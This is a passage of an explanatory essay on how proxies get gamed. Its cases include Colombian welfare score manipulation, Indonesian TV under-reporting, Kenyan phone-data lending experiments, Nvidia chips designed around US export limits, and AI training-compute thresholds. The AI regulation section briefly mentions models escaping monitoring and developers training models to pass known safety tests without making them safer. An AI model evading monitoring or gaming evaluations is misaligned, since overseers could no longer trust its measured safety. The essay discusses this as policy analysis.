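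A profile feature is also more reliable if the account owner cannot edit it. Owners can rewrite a biography in a minute, but only the platform can change an account's creation date. The date can still mislead when an account has been bought or stolen, because the new user gets its real history too. Katyal suggests looking for a sudden change in behaviour in such cases.

A feature used to identify genuine accounts must also be one that honest people can show. Judging accounts by age counts against every newcomer, and expecting a long record of posts counts against people who mostly read. One of the accounts Botometer flagged belonged to a woman who had posted only once, in July 2017, to ask Microsoft for help with her account.

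## Household assets and phone use as signs of income

Rich countries can use tax records to identify poor families who need help. In many poorer countries, most people farm or work informally, so the state cannot see what they earn, though it can see what they own. In a *proxy means test*, officials score each household on its visible assets and family circumstances, and give aid to households on the right side of a cut-off. The target category is poor households, and the proxy is a qualifying score. People facing this test gain by looking poor, unlike operators of fake accounts, who try to look established.

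Statisticians build the formula from a survey of a fairly small sample, which records both what each household spends and what it owns. Interviewers then visit millions of homes and ask only about assets and family members, and a computer predicts each household's spending. Suppose, to use an invented formula, that

predicted monthly spending per person = $40 + $15 for a television + $10 for brick walls − $5 for each child.

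A family with a television, brick walls and three children has a predicted figure of $50. If the cut-off is $45, the family gets nothing. Without the television the figure would be $35, and the family would qualify.

The family could hide its television, which makes the register less accurate. It could also sell the television or never buy one. Economists worry about families giving up goods in this way because the test then works like a tax on everything it counts. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case in which England and Scotland taxed windows as a sign of wealth in the 18th and 19th centuries, and owners boarded them up.

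### Colombia's cut-off at 47 points

Colombia introduced a test of this kind, called SISBEN, in the early 1990s. It scored families from 0 for the poorest to 100 for the least poor, based on about 24 questions about utilities, housing, schooling and family members. In towns, families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance and, after 2002, for other programmes. The central government supplied the questionnaire and software, and municipal staff interviewed families and entered the answers.

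Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million urban residents whom municipalities interviewed between 1994 and 2003. In the early years, they found no clear break in the scores at 47, the eligibility cutoff. Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people had scores at or just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003.

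By a rough estimate, three million people in a country of about 40 million had their scores changed. That is about a third as many as should have qualified, according to independent surveys. If everyone who should have qualified was also on the register, about one in four people with a qualifying score had it because someone altered the record. Camacho and Conover put the cost at about 7% of the health and social security budget.

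The evidence of false answers in Colombia points mainly to local officials, though there were also stories of families hiding their possessions from interviewers and borrowing other people's children. In one municipality, staff recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All had a score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk. Across the country, about 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half the people in a national survey from 1993, and 91% had their interview after 1997.

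When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, the results usually matched, so officials mostly had not overwritten the final score, and someone must have changed the answers first. The manipulation was cruder in eight municipalities, which recorded a score of zero for 14,354 families. Honest answers would almost never produce that score.

Winning votes was a likely motive for lowering scores. Before officials had the formula, many people thought that an interview was enough to get benefits, and the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections. Once officials could also lower scores, the break at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral election had been close. The association was modest, with a one-standard-deviation rise in competitiveness going with a break 0.18 standard deviations larger. But it appeared only in the six months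 before an election, when campaigning was legal. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another office later.

Colombia's deep recession in 1999 would not explain why scores piled up at exactly 47, although it could have pushed many families below the cut-off. Camacho and Conover also calculated scores from national household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003 and found no break. Nobody had anything to gain from a low score in these surveys, so they served the same purpose as a random audit.

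The formula must have missed some poor families, and an official who lowered their scores corrected a mistake. Camacho and Conover could not tell how many of the three million scores were corrected in this way. The government began a second census in 2003 with new questions and a secret formula, and it restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. According to research that Camacho and Conover cite, individuals manipulated the second census too.

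### Televisions in Indonesia

Indonesia has carried out a similar census about every three years since 2005 and has never published its formula. In 2015 interviewers visited 25 million households, about 40% of the population. The government held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the census would help decide who received aid, but it did not explain which answers counted.

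Banerjee and colleagues worked with the government to turn this census into an experiment. In some of the 34 provinces, chosen at random, the form had a question about whether the household had a flat-screen television. In the rest, it had a question about the number of rooms in the home. A second random draw decided whether the form had a question about mobile phone SIM cards or a modern toilet. Because the television question was assigned at random, a later difference in televisions between the two groups of provinces was probably due to the question.

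In March 2016, a separate national survey asked about all four items. It had no bearing on aid, but households in the provinces with the television question were 1.7 percentage points (15%) less likely to report owning a television. About 11% of all households reported owning one. By March 2017 the difference had almost disappeared. The questions about rooms, toilets and SIM cards had no detectable effect in either year.

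To find out whether people had bought fewer televisions, the researchers obtained monthly sales figures from a market research firm that covered 85% to 90% of the market. Sales of new televisions would have had to fall by 61% to reduce ownership by 15% in six months, but the data rule out a fall of more than about 4%. At least 96% of the drop in reported ownership therefore came from people not reporting televisions they owned.

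Families had good reason to deny owning a television. Banerjee and colleagues calculated that not reporting one would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. Families did not know these figures, but they could guess that a flat screen would be taken as a sign of wealth. A television is also easier to hide than a toilet or a room, especially from an interviewer who walks through the house.

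The experiment measured what people told a later survey, so it does not show how many lied in the census itself. The sales data end in December 2016, well before the next census was due, so they would miss any households that delayed buying a television as it approached. The government also did not use the new questions in its formula, so nobody could learn from a neighbour who had lost aid because of a television.

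### Why the Colombian score bent further

The number of questions does not explain the difference between Indonesia and Colombia. Indonesia's test used 34 housing characteristics and assets, but Colombia's formula was complicated too, with about 16 billion possible combinations of answers. Complexity offers little protection once people have the formula, because they can work out which answers will qualify them.

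Colombian officials had the formula and controlled the records. Typing in a different answer took almost no effort, and one person could do it for thousands of families. An Indonesian family had to guess which answers mattered and could change only its own. Lying was easy, but doing without a television meant giving up something the family wanted in exchange for an uncertain benefit a few years later. A family that understood the Indonesian test perfectly would have faced the equivalent of a 15% tax on consumption. That is high enough to change what people buy, so ignorance of the formula probably helped keep sales steady.

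The Colombian study looked for altered records, but Banerjee and colleagues did not look for them in the Indonesian register, so their results do not show that Indonesian officials were more honest. The independent surveys in Colombia showed no break at 47, which suggests that people there also did not change what they owned in order to qualify. In both countries, the change was mainly in the record of what people owned.

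### Why unequal costs scramble a ranking

How far people change a feature depends on what they gain and what it costs them. Suppose a lender offers larger loans to people who score higher on some measure x, such as the number of calls they make. Each extra unit of x is worth b to the applicant. A person who would naturally have the value x0 can move away from it at a cost of (c/2)(x − x0)², where c is that person's manipulation cost. The applicant chooses x to maximise

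b × x − (c/2)(x − x0)².

The first steps are cheap and later ones are increasingly expensive. One more unit brings in b and costs c × (x − x0), so the applicant stops when the two are equal, at

x = x0 + b/c.

If b = 2, someone with c = 1 moves by 2, and someone with c = 4 moves by 0.5. The table shows four invented applicants, and the lender wants to accept the best two.

| Applicant | Natural value x0 | Value if everyone has c = 1 | Own cost c | Value with own cost |
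|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Brian | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Carol | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| David | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

When everyone has the same cost, everyone moves by 2 and the order stays the same. The lender still picks Amina and Brian, and can recover their natural values by subtracting 2. The proxy works as well as before, but the applicants are worse off because each has spent 2 without improving their rank.

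When costs differ, Carol overtakes Brian and gets his loan. The lender cannot correct for this without knowing each applicant's cost. An applicant with c = 1 who starts less than 1.5 behind one with c = 4 overtakes them, because their shifts differ by 1.5. Giving the feature less weight reduces the problem. If b were 0.5, the shifts would be 0.5 and 0.125, and none of the four applicants would change places.

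Differences in how easily people can change a feature can occasionally help a lender. If the people the lender wants can change it more easily than others, the gap between the two groups on that feature will widen.

In Colombia, the shifts in scores differed between municipalities. A family with an honest score of 48 got no insurance, while a better-off family elsewhere could qualify because its mayor needed votes. Close elections gave officials more to gain from manipulating scores, and scrutiny presumably discouraged it. Municipalities with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation did have slightly smaller breaks in the score distribution at the cutoff of 47.

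### Strategic classification

Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced this kind of problem to computer science in 2016 under the name *strategic classification*. An operator announces a rule, people who know the rule change their features if the benefit is worth the effort or expense, and the operator tries to choose the rule that will work best after those changes. The decision is usually a yes or a no, so people change their features just enough to be accepted or don't change them at all.

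Suppose a loan is worth 2 to each applicant, and the lender wants to accept everyone whose natural value is at least 5. If c = 1, an applicant will move up to 2 units to get the loan, because moving further would cost more than the loan is worth. The lender can therefore set the cut-off at 7. Everyone who starts at 5 or above will reach it, and nobody else will. The lender makes no mistakes, but a good applicant who starts at 5.5 has to spend 1.125 to reach the cut-off.

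If some applicants have a high cost of c = 4, they will move at most 1 unit, and no single cut-off is right for everyone. The lender turns away good applicants with high costs who start between 5 and 6 if the cut-off is 7, and accepts bad applicants with low costs who start between 4 and 5 if it is 6.

According to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), Hardt and colleagues showed that, in general, no known algorithm can find even a nearly optimal rule in a reasonable time, but they gave an efficient method for certain kinds of cost. All of this assumes that the operator knows the costs, which Björkegren and colleagues set out to measure.

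### Paying people in Nairobi to change their phone use

Many lenders in Kenya look at how applicants use their phones to decide whether to give them small loans. At the time of the experiment, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Borrowers have reason to game these systems. In 2015 Bloomberg reported that a fraudster had studied one lender's decisions for months and then taken $30,000 in a day.

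Björkegren and colleagues built a similar app and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to install it. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many texts they sent. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants small weekly rewards instead.

In some weeks participants got a flat payment, and the app recorded their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen price for a randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A shilling was worth about one US cent. The researchers worked out c for each behaviour by comparing how much people changed at different prices. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists more than 60 of these costs. The last column of the table applies the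 b/c formula to a price of one cent.

| Behaviour in a week | Estimated c | Predicted change at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who sent a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were much easier to change than calls, which cost more. Participants had more control over how many calls they made than how many they received. Simple counts were also easier to change than patterns, such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day.

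Some of the individual estimates are rough. When the app paid people to send texts, they sent an estimated 24.5 more for each cent paid, with a standard error of 16, so that result alone could be chance. Taken together, though, the responses clearly show that people changed the behaviours the app paid them to change. Payment for one behaviour could also alter another. When the app rewarded missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring.

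Some people also found it easier than others to change their behaviour, as with Amina and Carol. Someone at the 90th percentile for ease found it about twice as easy as someone at the 10th. People who said they had advanced technical skills found it 9% easier on average. Most of the variation had no visible explanation, so a lender could not simply correct for it.

### A rule that expects people to adapt

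The researchers then used the app to predict participants' characteristics, including income and intelligence. For each characteristic, they made two formulas, each with up to three features. The standard formula gave most weight to the features that best predicted the characteristic in the weeks with flat payments. The robust formula also accounted for how much each feature would change once it affected people's pay. For income, the weights in cents were as follows.

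| Behaviour | Estimated c | Standard weight | Robust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

People with higher incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts. According to the model, a participant who knew the standard formula would send about 11 fewer texts a week to look rich (0.395 / 0.035). The robust formula gives texts sent almost three quarters less weight, which reduces the predicted change to about 3 texts a week. It keeps most of the weight on calls, which are harder to change.

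Dropping every feature that is easy to change did worse than the robust formula in the researchers' simulations, because even a feature that people can manipulate contains some information.

In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to participants it judged to have a certain characteristic, such as a high income. Some saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula it used to judge them and a calculator showing what each change in behaviour would earn. People without the formula were often wrong about what to do, and only 38.5% of the average changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% among those who had it.

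The researchers measured a formula's typical error as the dollar gap between what people received and what they should have received given their true characteristics. The table combines the results for all the characteristics.

| | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Formula disclosed, as predicted by the model | $7.78 | $4.02 |

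Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23%. A robust formula, when disclosed, had an error only 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard formula. An operator that had to publish its formula could therefore avoid more than half of the added error by switching to the robust one.

These figures are higher than those in an earlier version of the paper from July 2023, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, which reported losses of 17% for the standard formula and 6% for the robust one. The 6% was the robust formula's own loss from disclosure, which works out at about 11% in the 2025 data. The current 9.3% figure is the loss from switching from a secret standard formula to a disclosed robust one, which was less than 8% in the 2023 version. The robust formula does better in both versions, but disclosure harms it more than the early figures suggested.

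The advantage is clear only when the researchers combine all the characteristics. For income alone, the disclosed robust formula had an error of $3.48 and the standard one $3.68. With fewer than 100 weekly observations for each, that difference could easily be chance. Several of the other characteristics concerned phone use, such as how many texts a person had sent at the start of the study. Texting is a natural predictor of that and is very easy to change, so these cases may have favoured the robust formula.

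### From the experiment to real lending

Participants who knew the formula typically earned $3 to $4 a week, close to the average small digital loan in Kenya at the time ($4.80) but far less than the value of a mortgage or several years of health insurance. With more at stake, b rises and people change their behavior more. They might also find easier methods that aren't worth the trouble for a few dollars, such as paying someone else to generate the right record, which would lower c.

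The participants were volunteers who could travel to a laboratory in Nairobi, and some had taken part in earlier experiments there. They agreed to let an app monitor their phones, so they may have been unusually comfortable with technology or keen to earn small sums. Phone data predicted their characteristics poorly to begin with, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income. The experiment could not show whether a robust formula would pick borrowers who repay, because nobody borrowed anything.

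Estimates of how hard it is for people to change each kind of phone use may be wrong a year later. If phone companies made calls free, people could change the number of calls they make almost as easily as the number of texts, and the robust formula for income would rely on the wrong feature. A lender would then have to repeat the experiment or find a cheaper way to make new estimates.

One possibility is to ask people how easy each behaviour is to change. The researchers had 171 people, including academics and staff of the Nairobi laboratory, guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for different behaviours. The guesses correlated only loosely (0.30) with the measured difficulty of changing each behaviour. In a simulation for income, a formula based on the guesses still achieved about four fifths of the improvement that the measured difficulty did, but for intelligence it achieved no improvement.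 A rough idea of which behaviours are easy to change may therefore be useful even when the exact figures are wrong.

### People who respond less rationally than the model assumes

The model predicted that disclosure would raise the standard formula's error to $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust formula was nearly correct. Participants evidently did not exploit the standard formula as fully as they could have, even though they had a calculator.

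In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) try to describe such people better by using prospect theory, an account of how people choose between uncertain outcomes. In this theory, losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, people judge results against a personal reference point, and they exaggerate small chances. A loan applicant just below the cut-off may make an extra effort, while one far below may give up, even when the effort would have been worthwhile.

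Lv and colleagues identify two mistakes that an operator can make by assuming perfect rationality. *Over-defence* means guarding against changes that people do not make. In the loan example, the lender raised the cut-off from 5 to 7 because it expected everyone to move by up to 2. If applicants don't move, perhaps because they are honest or think they have no chance, the lender rejects every good applicant between 5 and 7. *Under-defence* means guarding too little, because people are so afraid of rejection, or so hopeful, that they change their features more than the model predicts. Lv and colleagues prove that accuracy falls in both cases if enough people depart far enough from the rational response, and propose a way to train a classifier that allows for these biases.

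It is hard to know in advance which biases will matter. In the Kenyan experiment, people seemed to respond less strongly when the app deducted money than when it added it, the opposite of what loss aversion predicts. The cause may be simple, such as that someone who sends few texts has few to give up, but the result is a reason to measure responses before building a theory of them into a lending rule.

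People also need time to learn. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models borrowers who gradually adopt whatever has worked, while lenders adjust their standards. Lenders tend to become strict, which forces good borrowers to spend more on proving themselves. Detecting false information better and telling rejected applicants how they could actually improve both reduce that burden. Faster retraining by lenders can leave more unqualified borrowers gaming the system.

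Couto and colleagues' theoretical model uses no data on real borrowers, but gradual learning would help explain why Kenyans who did not know the formula so often changed the wrong behaviour. It does not obviously explain what happened in Indonesia, where people began to under-report their televisions within months but had stopped doing so a year later. They may have forgotten the question, since the next census was still some way off.

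## Chip speed and training compute as signs of AI capability

The United States has restricted chip exports to China based on chip speed since 2022. Laws in the European Union and California use *training compute*, the number of calculations used to train an artificial intelligence model, to decide which models need closer oversight. Manufacturers publish the speed of their chips, whereas an export official cannot tell from a chip whether its buyer will use it to design weapons or to recommend films. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, but regulators cannot examine what a model is able to do until a company has trained it.

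### The October 2022 limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls, announced the first chip limits on 7 October 2022. It wanted to keep advanced computing away from China's weapons designers, armed forces and surveillance agencies. It said that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it harder to tell which items were for restricted uses.

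A chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, and it had to reach 4,800 on a measure of processing power:

processing score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

A chip scores 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Exporters could look up the speeds, because the rule used the highest figure the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. The data rate mattered because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results.

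The Bureau expected to refuse most licence applications, so the rule was close to a ban. But it covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by lowering either number.

### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had two products above the limits, the A100 and the newer H100. It made three other chips for China. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds. The last column shows the processing score per square millimetre of chip area, a measure that became important in the second rule.

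| Chip | When it became public | Processing score | Data rate (GB/s) | Score per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Before the rules | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 |
| H100 | Before the rules | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 |
| A800 | November 2022, 1 month after the first rule | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 |
| H800 | March 2023, 5 months after the first rule | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 |
| H20 | November 2023, 1 month after the second rule | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 |

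The A800 was an A100 with a slower connection to other chips. Nvidia could respond within a month partly because the government had told it in August 2022 that it would need licences for the A100 and H100. The H800 had all the processing power of the H100 but less than half its data rate. This was evasion, but it was legal, unlike splitting cash deposits to stay under $10,000.

A slower connection makes training less efficient, but engineers can partly work around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using software designed to keep the chips computing while data moved between them. V3 came close to the leading American models of the time. The first rule had made training in China somewhat harder but had not prevented it.

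### The replacement and the H20

The Bureau replaced the limits on 17 October 2023, a year after the first rule and seven months after the H800 appeared. It dropped the data rate as a criterion, so slowing a chip's connection no longer helped it avoid the restrictions. It also added *performance density*, the score per square millimetre, because manufacturers could otherwise have sold several small chips that each stayed under the limit and together did the work of a large one.

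Export Compliance Daily quotes the Bureau's explanation that some chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The new rule had two tiers of control, with stricter treatment for the more powerful chips. Together they covered these combinations:

| Processing score | Performance density needed for the rule to apply |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
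| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |

The H20 has a score of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just below the density limit for the bottom row. With 32 more points, it would have fallen into the middle row, where its density would have been far over the limit. Press reports described the chip within a month of the new rule, and distributors in China were taking orders by early 2024.

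Nvidia had to give up much more performance to get under the second rule's limit. To make the A800, it cut the A100's data rate by a third, but the H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing power. A buyer would need almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100, and would have to house, power and connect them all. The second rule therefore worked much better than the first for training.

But the H20 reads data from its memory about a fifth faster than the H100. A chip running a model has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for this work. The H20 was therefore a poor substitute for the H100 in training new models but a good one in running them, and whether it defeated the rule depends on whether the Bureau wanted to slow training in China or prevent China from running models on a large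 scale. Running models became more important after 2023, as developers released models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### From a limit to a case-by-case decision

In April 2025, 18 months after the second rule, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory speed or data rate. Three months later, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from the sales.

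In January 2026 the Bureau relaxed its policy further. It began reviewing applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. That range includes Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing score as the H100 and faster memory. The limit of 4,800 still determined whether an exporter needed a licence, but a score above it no longer meant almost certain refusal.

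These later changes differ from the A800 case because the government changed its mind about which chips China should have. The H20 did not become more powerful between its release and April 2025, and the H200 was far above the old limits. Anyone judging the speed limits by how many powerful chips reached China would have to separate the chips that Nvidia designed to fit the rules from those that officials chose to let through.

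### What the compute thresholds trigger

Third Way, an American think tank, says that laws most often use training compute to define a *frontier model*, meaning one of the most capable. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, it regulates any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places further duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

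| Law | Who or what it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model above 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission; test the model; reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; protect it from theft |
| SB 53, all frontier developers | A company with at least one model above 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report for each new frontier model; report safety incidents |
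| SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, with revenue above $500 million | Also publish a safety framework; send the state regular assessments of catastrophic risk |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses a systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold. Californian developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, according to a second article in the National Law Review.

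New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for incident reports. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered cheaper models made by *distillation*, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. A distilled model can be much more capable than its own training compute would suggest.

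### Frontier models below the line

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included some that set new performance records. A post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's remark that many used "considerably less". It adds that the count includes the later stages of training. This matters because SB 53 also counts those stages.

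Read literally, the law did not count most of the year's Claude models as frontier models, and Anthropic did not have to publish transparency reports for them. If the category is meant to capture models at the frontier, California's threshold now misses some of them. However, Anthropic keeps its duties as a company if it has trained even one model above the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26. A model below the Californian threshold may also be well above the European one.

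An outsider's estimate of a model's training compute can be far off. Nesov had guessed that some Claude models took 3 × 10^26 operations, and lowered the estimate after Kaplan's statement. A regulator relying on the first guess would probably have put these models on the wrong side of the compute threshold.

The legal count also leaves out the bit length of each operation, which the chip rule includes. SB 53 counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although modern chips perform 8-bit operations at least twice as fast. Two training runs can therefore have the same legal count but quite different costs.

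### Designing to the line or drifting below it

There is very strong evidence that Nvidia designed its chips to fit the limits. The A800 and H800 differ from the originals mainly in the one specification that exempted them from the rule, and the H20 fell just below two limits. Nvidia also said publicly that the A800 met the government's test.

Kaplan's figures look more like background drift, since Kaplan attributes them to better algorithms, which let a company get the same ability from fewer calculations. If Anthropic had been designing its models to avoid the law, they would probably have clustered just below 10^26 calculations, as Colombian welfare scores clustered at 47. Models that used considerably less don't fit that pattern. Anthropic would also have gained little, because avoiding a transparency report is worth far less than a better model. A small company about to train its first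 model above 10^26 would have a stronger reason to stay below, since that model would bring it under SB 53 for the first time.

Some of the gain comes from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards good results. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. These comparisons show that pretraining results are an incomplete guide to ability, but not how much of the later gain came from better methods and how much from extra compute.

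*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports another sign of rapid change, based on data on 13 OpenAI models. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Better algorithms could explain this, but so could larger training runs or more suitable data, so the faster fall is weaker evidence of drift than Kaplan's compute figures. The models' measured capabilities did not speed up by the same amount.

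Drift of this kind also affects proposals to control AI by monitoring large computing centres. backslashN discusses one called Plan A, which would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that governments monitor every centre large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier training needs less compute, an unmonitored centre could become dangerous sooner. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. Nesov guesses that improvements in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given model to about a third, so a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations would still take 10^26.

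### The case for a cheap first filter

Training compute is easier to defend as a way for regulators to decide where to look first than as a precise measure of danger, which few people claim it is. The California Department of Technology, which has to review SB 53's definitions, must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on the first two. A company planning a large training run has to budget for the compute anyway, but it cannot test the model until it exists.

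A filter that flags many harmless models is also acceptable if the next step is easy. An unnecessary transparency report takes some staff time, while the 2022 chip rule could shut a company out of a whole market. Most software developers use far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the threshold spares them from having to prove their products are safe.

A second check can correct only one kind of error, which weakens this defence. A regulator can examine a flagged model and find it harmless, but perhaps nobody will examine a dangerous model that the filter missed. Better algorithms cause more of these misses, while cheaper computing pushes more ordinary models above a fixed threshold, much as inflation pushed more everyday transactions above the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold. A threshold can therefore become too loose and too strict at the same time, and raising or lowering it would fix one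 problem while making the other worse.

The California legislature foresaw part of this when it acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces these findings.

### Capability tests, company criteria and revision

The most direct alternative is to test what a model can do. Anthropic proposes combining such tests with checks on whether a model can escape monitoring and how much of the work of building new models AI does. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal processes. In November 2026, California's government recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, along with baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading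 AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Tests measure danger much more directly than compute does. But they take time and skilled staff, and a test that misses a dangerous ability makes a model look safer than it is. Developers could also train a model to do well on a known safety test without making it safer.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and pause at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone could encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which may bring its own safety risks. The measure would then lose its value through deliberate adaptation as well as drift.

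Other proposals classify the company instead of the model. A Michigan bill would cover any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Total spending is harder to keep low than the compute for one training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's study for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

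An H100 that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours to complete 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent in the quarter. Much of the rest presumably went on serving customers, experiments and other training runs, none of which is included in the compute count for a single model.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies divide their compute, how much of their research AI leads and how well they oversee AI agents. These figures would show more about a large developer than its revenue does. But criteria based on a company's characteristics would miss a small firm that distils a powerful model cheaply, and a spending limit could burden a large firm whose models are harmless.

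California also requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions in SB 53, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers replaced that power with the annual report, so the threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature passes a new law.

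## How to notice that a proxy has stopped working

California reviews its compute threshold once a year, but a bank or a shop needs to know much sooner that a proxy has failed. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) notes that machine learning systems tend to fail silently when their inputs change. An operator can track the number of flags, track the features of incoming cases, or check the true status of a sample of cases.

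In the supermarket example, the guard stopped anyone with a large rucksack. Then 200 thieves left their rucksacks at home, while a charge for carrier bags doubled the number of honest customers with large rucksacks. Suppose the charge also cut the share of visitors leaving with one of the shop's carrier bags from 60% to 40%.

| What the shop measures | At launch | After both changes |
|---|---|---|
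| Customers stopped | 590 | 580 |
| Visitors with a large rucksack | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| Visitors with a shop carrier bag | 60% | 40% |
| Stopped customers who had stolen | 68% | 34% |
| Thieves among customers not stopped | 1.1% | 3.2% |

A manager can't tell from the number of stops that the rule has got worse. The rucksack share doesn't help either, because it is the same number divided by the week's 10,000 visitors. The carrier-bag figure changes a lot, but it would have changed just as much if every thief had kept his rucksack. Only the last two rows show the decline, and someone has to find out who stole to fill them in.

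### A test on features

A *two-sample test* estimates whether two batches of cases could have come from the same population. It needs no labels. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, describe a version called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In the shop it would work like this:

1. Take a batch of customers from launch and a batch from this week.
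2. Score how similar each pair of customers is. In the simplest case, a pair scores 1 if both have a carrier bag or neither does, and 0 otherwise.
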